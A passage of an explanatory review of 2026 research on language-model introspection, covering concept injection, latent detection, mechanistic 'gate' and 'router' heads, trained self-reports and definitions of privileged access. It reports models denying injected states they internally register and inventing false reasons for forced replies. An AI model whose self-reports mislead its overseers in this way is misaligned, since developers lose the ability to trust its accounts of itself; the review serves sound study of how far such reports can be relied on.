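They then asked the model in words which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. They measured its preference between the possible answers in the same way, and calculated how well a model's stated preferences correlated with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

Suppose a model's statements correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, 0.20 with those of a near-twin, and 0.12 with those of an unrelated model. If we compared it only with the unrelated model, it would seem to have special access to itself. But the comparison with the near-twin shows that its statements describe any sufficiently similar model equally well.

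These numbers are invented, but the real results had the same pattern. For the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a useful comparison, stated and direct preferences never correlated above 0.25, even within one model. Models' statements matched their own probabilities no better than we would expect from similarity alone. The same was true when models chose the next word of a text, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree. Misunderstanding the grammar questions can't be the whole explanation, because the models answered most of them correctly.

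Song and colleagues think similarity may also explain the earlier result, since GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ in many ways. They may be right, but their own experiment doesn't show it, because it tested a different kind of state in models that hadn't been trained to predict themselves. A more direct test would train a model nearly identical to GPT-4o to predict GPT-4o. If that model did as well as GPT-4o does at predicting itself, similarity would explain the advantage.

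Even then, the suggested mechanism could be real. A model very similar to GPT-4o could compute its own answer internally, report a property of that answer, and usually be right about GPT-4o too. The similarity would explain why that model predicted GPT-4o successfully, but it would not show that either model was guessing.

### Planting a state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a more direct method, concept injection. To find a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

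The prompt explained that injections were possible, but its text was the same with or without one, so the model couldn't tell from the text whether an injection had taken place. Martorell and Bianchi found in *Don't Ask* that questions can disturb the states they ask about. Here the control trials used the same question, so its effect can't explain why the model answered differently after an injection.

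Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already produced.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it.

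The last criterion is the hardest to test. If we inject "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the injection makes that word likely. Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether there was an injected thought, which an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself answer. Lindsey regards this evidence as indirect, since the experiments didn't identify the representation itself.

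A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The other Claude models did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, although some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many.

Several controls tested simpler explanations. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming detection just to mention the word. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and the model reported detecting them in only 9 of 100 trials. But the results depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked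 only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

A 20% success rate makes a positive report much more informative than the absence of one. If half of all trials contain an injection and there are no false alarms, the absence of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because seeing none in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If only 1 conversation in 100 contained an injection, a 3% false-alarm rate would make about 94% of positive reports false.

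In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to reply with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the forced reply, the model more often said the word was intentional and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or the matching one only after the reply, didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity, even when the reason it gave was false.

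### Signals that don't reach the answer

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before asking their question. They injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an opening exchange, including a reply they had written in advance. The text contained no clue to the injection, so the model could detect it only from the stored results of its earlier processing.

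| Background in the prompt | Probability of "yes" without an injection | With an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document arguing that models can access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what its answer would be if processing stopped at a given layer. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. So the model could contain evidence of an injection and still deny it. In a separate test, it could often pick the injected concept from a list. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

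Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Uzay Macar and co-authors that suggests one reason for the denials. When Macar's team took a different model and suppressed its internal activity associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Part of the effect in the Qwen model may come from the model becoming less certain in general, rather than from detecting the injection. In the controls, an injection hardly changed its answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions with common wrong answers, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

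The model also did about as well when the prompt falsely said researchers had retrained it, so it apparently couldn't identify what they had actually done. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss a related objection by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their internal activity from matched changes to their input. The models may be detecting that something is unusual without identifying the cause as internal.

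A prompt that helps one model may not help another. The document that helped the Qwen model lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The components that carry the report

When a model is asked a yes-or-no question about whether a concept was injected, a general tendency to say yes can bias its answer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by asking where the concept was injected. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to answer with the right label or "none". They used only the first token of its answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as evidence, and they didn't need another model to judge the reply.

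| Model | Right position after an injection | False alarms without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54% | 11% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was below 10% when Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same strength, and it stayed low when they put the concept's name in the text without an injection. They used only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the table overstates performance on concepts in general. The results also depended on the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, the LLaMA model falsely reported an injection in 87% of control trials.

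Zou and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" that affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affected which position it named. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still contained the position.

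They also combined gate-head values from an injection at one word with router-head values from an injection at another. The models named the word used for the router-head values in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word used for the gate-head values in 3% to 5%. This is strong evidence that information about the injection causes the report, but it doesn't show that the same heads carry reports about states that arise naturally.

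### Training models to report their states

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, planted preferences in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by training instead of by injection. They trained it to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each assigned random weights for five product features. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. In new conversations, they asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with weights calculated from its own choices.

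After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its statements correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The self-reports became accurate without any training in self-report. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them by common sense, and it was asked about them in separate conversations, where it couldn't see its earlier choices.

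Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the statements and the choices had a common cause inside the model. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose equally well but only one made accurate statements. For each model, they measured how important each trained component was for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of measurements was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, they also needed 8 to 12 times fewer of the components most important for one task to reproduce a given share of the other task's results.

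These scores overlapped too much to classify every model correctly. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, a model whose statements are true but come from a process unconnected to the one that produces its choices. Comparing its statements with its behaviour would not be enough alone to reveal this.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in ordinary use. Many recent models contain groups of small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asked the models which expert a particular layer had ranked highest for a particular word. Researchers can check the answer exactly, and in one of the models a random guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping also asked about the probabilities the model had given to possible next words.

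Geiping calculated each correct answer from the same run of the model used for training, so the answers stayed up to date as the model changed. When the internal state shifted during training, the reports mostly followed it. Geiping also gave less weight to answers that a simple table matching words to their usual experts would get right. The models learned to answer most types of question, but couldn't learn to report how much weight the leading expert had received.

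Another test kept the text the same while the state changed. When two experts are almost tied, rounding differences caused by how the computer groups its calculations can change which comes first. The trained model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had come first. A model that estimated the likely experts from the text would make the same mistake. However, reports remained more accurate than chance for most artificial changes to the choice of expert, which suggests that they depend partly on the state itself.

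### Causal links and privileged access

Whether these results count as introspection depends on the definition. Lindsey quotes a definition from Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Song, Mahowald and Hu, writing with Harvey Lederman, also require privileged access, meaning that introspection must be more reliable than any method that takes no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge.

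A report can satisfy the first definition and fail the second. Suppose a model writes stories at a temperature of either 0.5 or 1.5, then reads each one and says which setting produced it. Higher temperatures make its word choices stranger, so it is right 80% of the time. The temperature affects the report through the story, so the two are causally linked. But if another model reading the same stories is also right 80% of the time, the first model has no privileged access to its temperature.

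The experiments differ in the same way:

| Experiment | Evidence that the state causes the report | Could an outsider do as well? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted preferences (Atkinson and colleagues) | shared components | yes, by calculating the weights from the choices |
| Grammar judgements (Song and colleagues) | weak correlation only | yes, with a similar model |
| Self-prediction (Binder and colleagues) | predictions follow changed behaviour | a different model does worse; a near-twin might not |
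| Concept injection (Lindsey) | comparison with control trials | not from the text |

Privileged access is hard to define for software. An exact copy of a model can make every prediction the original makes, so the original can never outperform it. Geiping suggests that we must at least limit the outsider's computation or information. Access to a near-twin arguably gives an outsider special knowledge, in which case the control that Song and colleagues used is stricter than their definition requires. Someone deciding whether to ask a model about itself may find it more useful to compare the model with an outsider who has its behavioural records. By that standard, the detection of injected concepts adds information that the reports of planted preferences do not.

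In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a causal link is not enough for introspection. Her first reason is that introspection needs a subject who persists while introspecting, and language models lack the necessary psychological continuity. Different data centres may process different parts of the same conversation. She compares a model's first-person statements to a fictional character's diary, which may read as introspective even though nobody had the thoughts it describes. If she is right, privileged access would not be enough either.

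Zakharova's second reason is that genuine introspectors can't mistake somebody else's mental state for their own. A model that infers its temperature from a story could make this mistake, because it could use the same evidence to draw a conclusion about any other author. This objection is weaker against concept injection, where the text contains no evidence about anyone's state. Zakharova also objects that defining introspection as monitoring that guides behaviour would include ordinary self-regulation in systems that clearly don't introspect.

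Her arguments matter if we want to treat a model's reports as self-knowledge or as evidence of consciousness. They matter less for deciding whether to rely on a report that an injection occurred, because the report can be useful whether or not the model has a subject who detects the injection.

### What the evidence supports for current models

Some language models can report some of their internal states, and in the best experiments these reports depend on the states themselves. This is far from what philosophers call transparency. The evidence concerns injected words, trained preferences and technical details of processing. It gives little support to a model's account of its motives or of why it gave a particular answer.

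None of these experiments tested the leading systems of late 2026, so it is also unclear how well those would do. Lindsey's best results came from the two most capable models in the study, but among the others, more capable models weren't reliably better at detection. Song and colleagues found no special access even in models with more than 70 billion parameters, though on a different task.

Training can make reports much more accurate where researchers know the right answers. Researchers hope that a model trained on such questions would also answer more honestly about states nobody can check, but so far there is little evidence of this. Binder and colleagues saw no consistent improvement on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training questions, and Geiping found only a slight improvement on questions about hypothetical behaviour.

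Denials call for particular caution because both the Qwen model and Opus 4.1 often failed to report injections. When Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model in one reply denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. A developer who wants to rely on a model's denials could first plant known states in that model, ask it the same questions, and measure how often it fails to report them.
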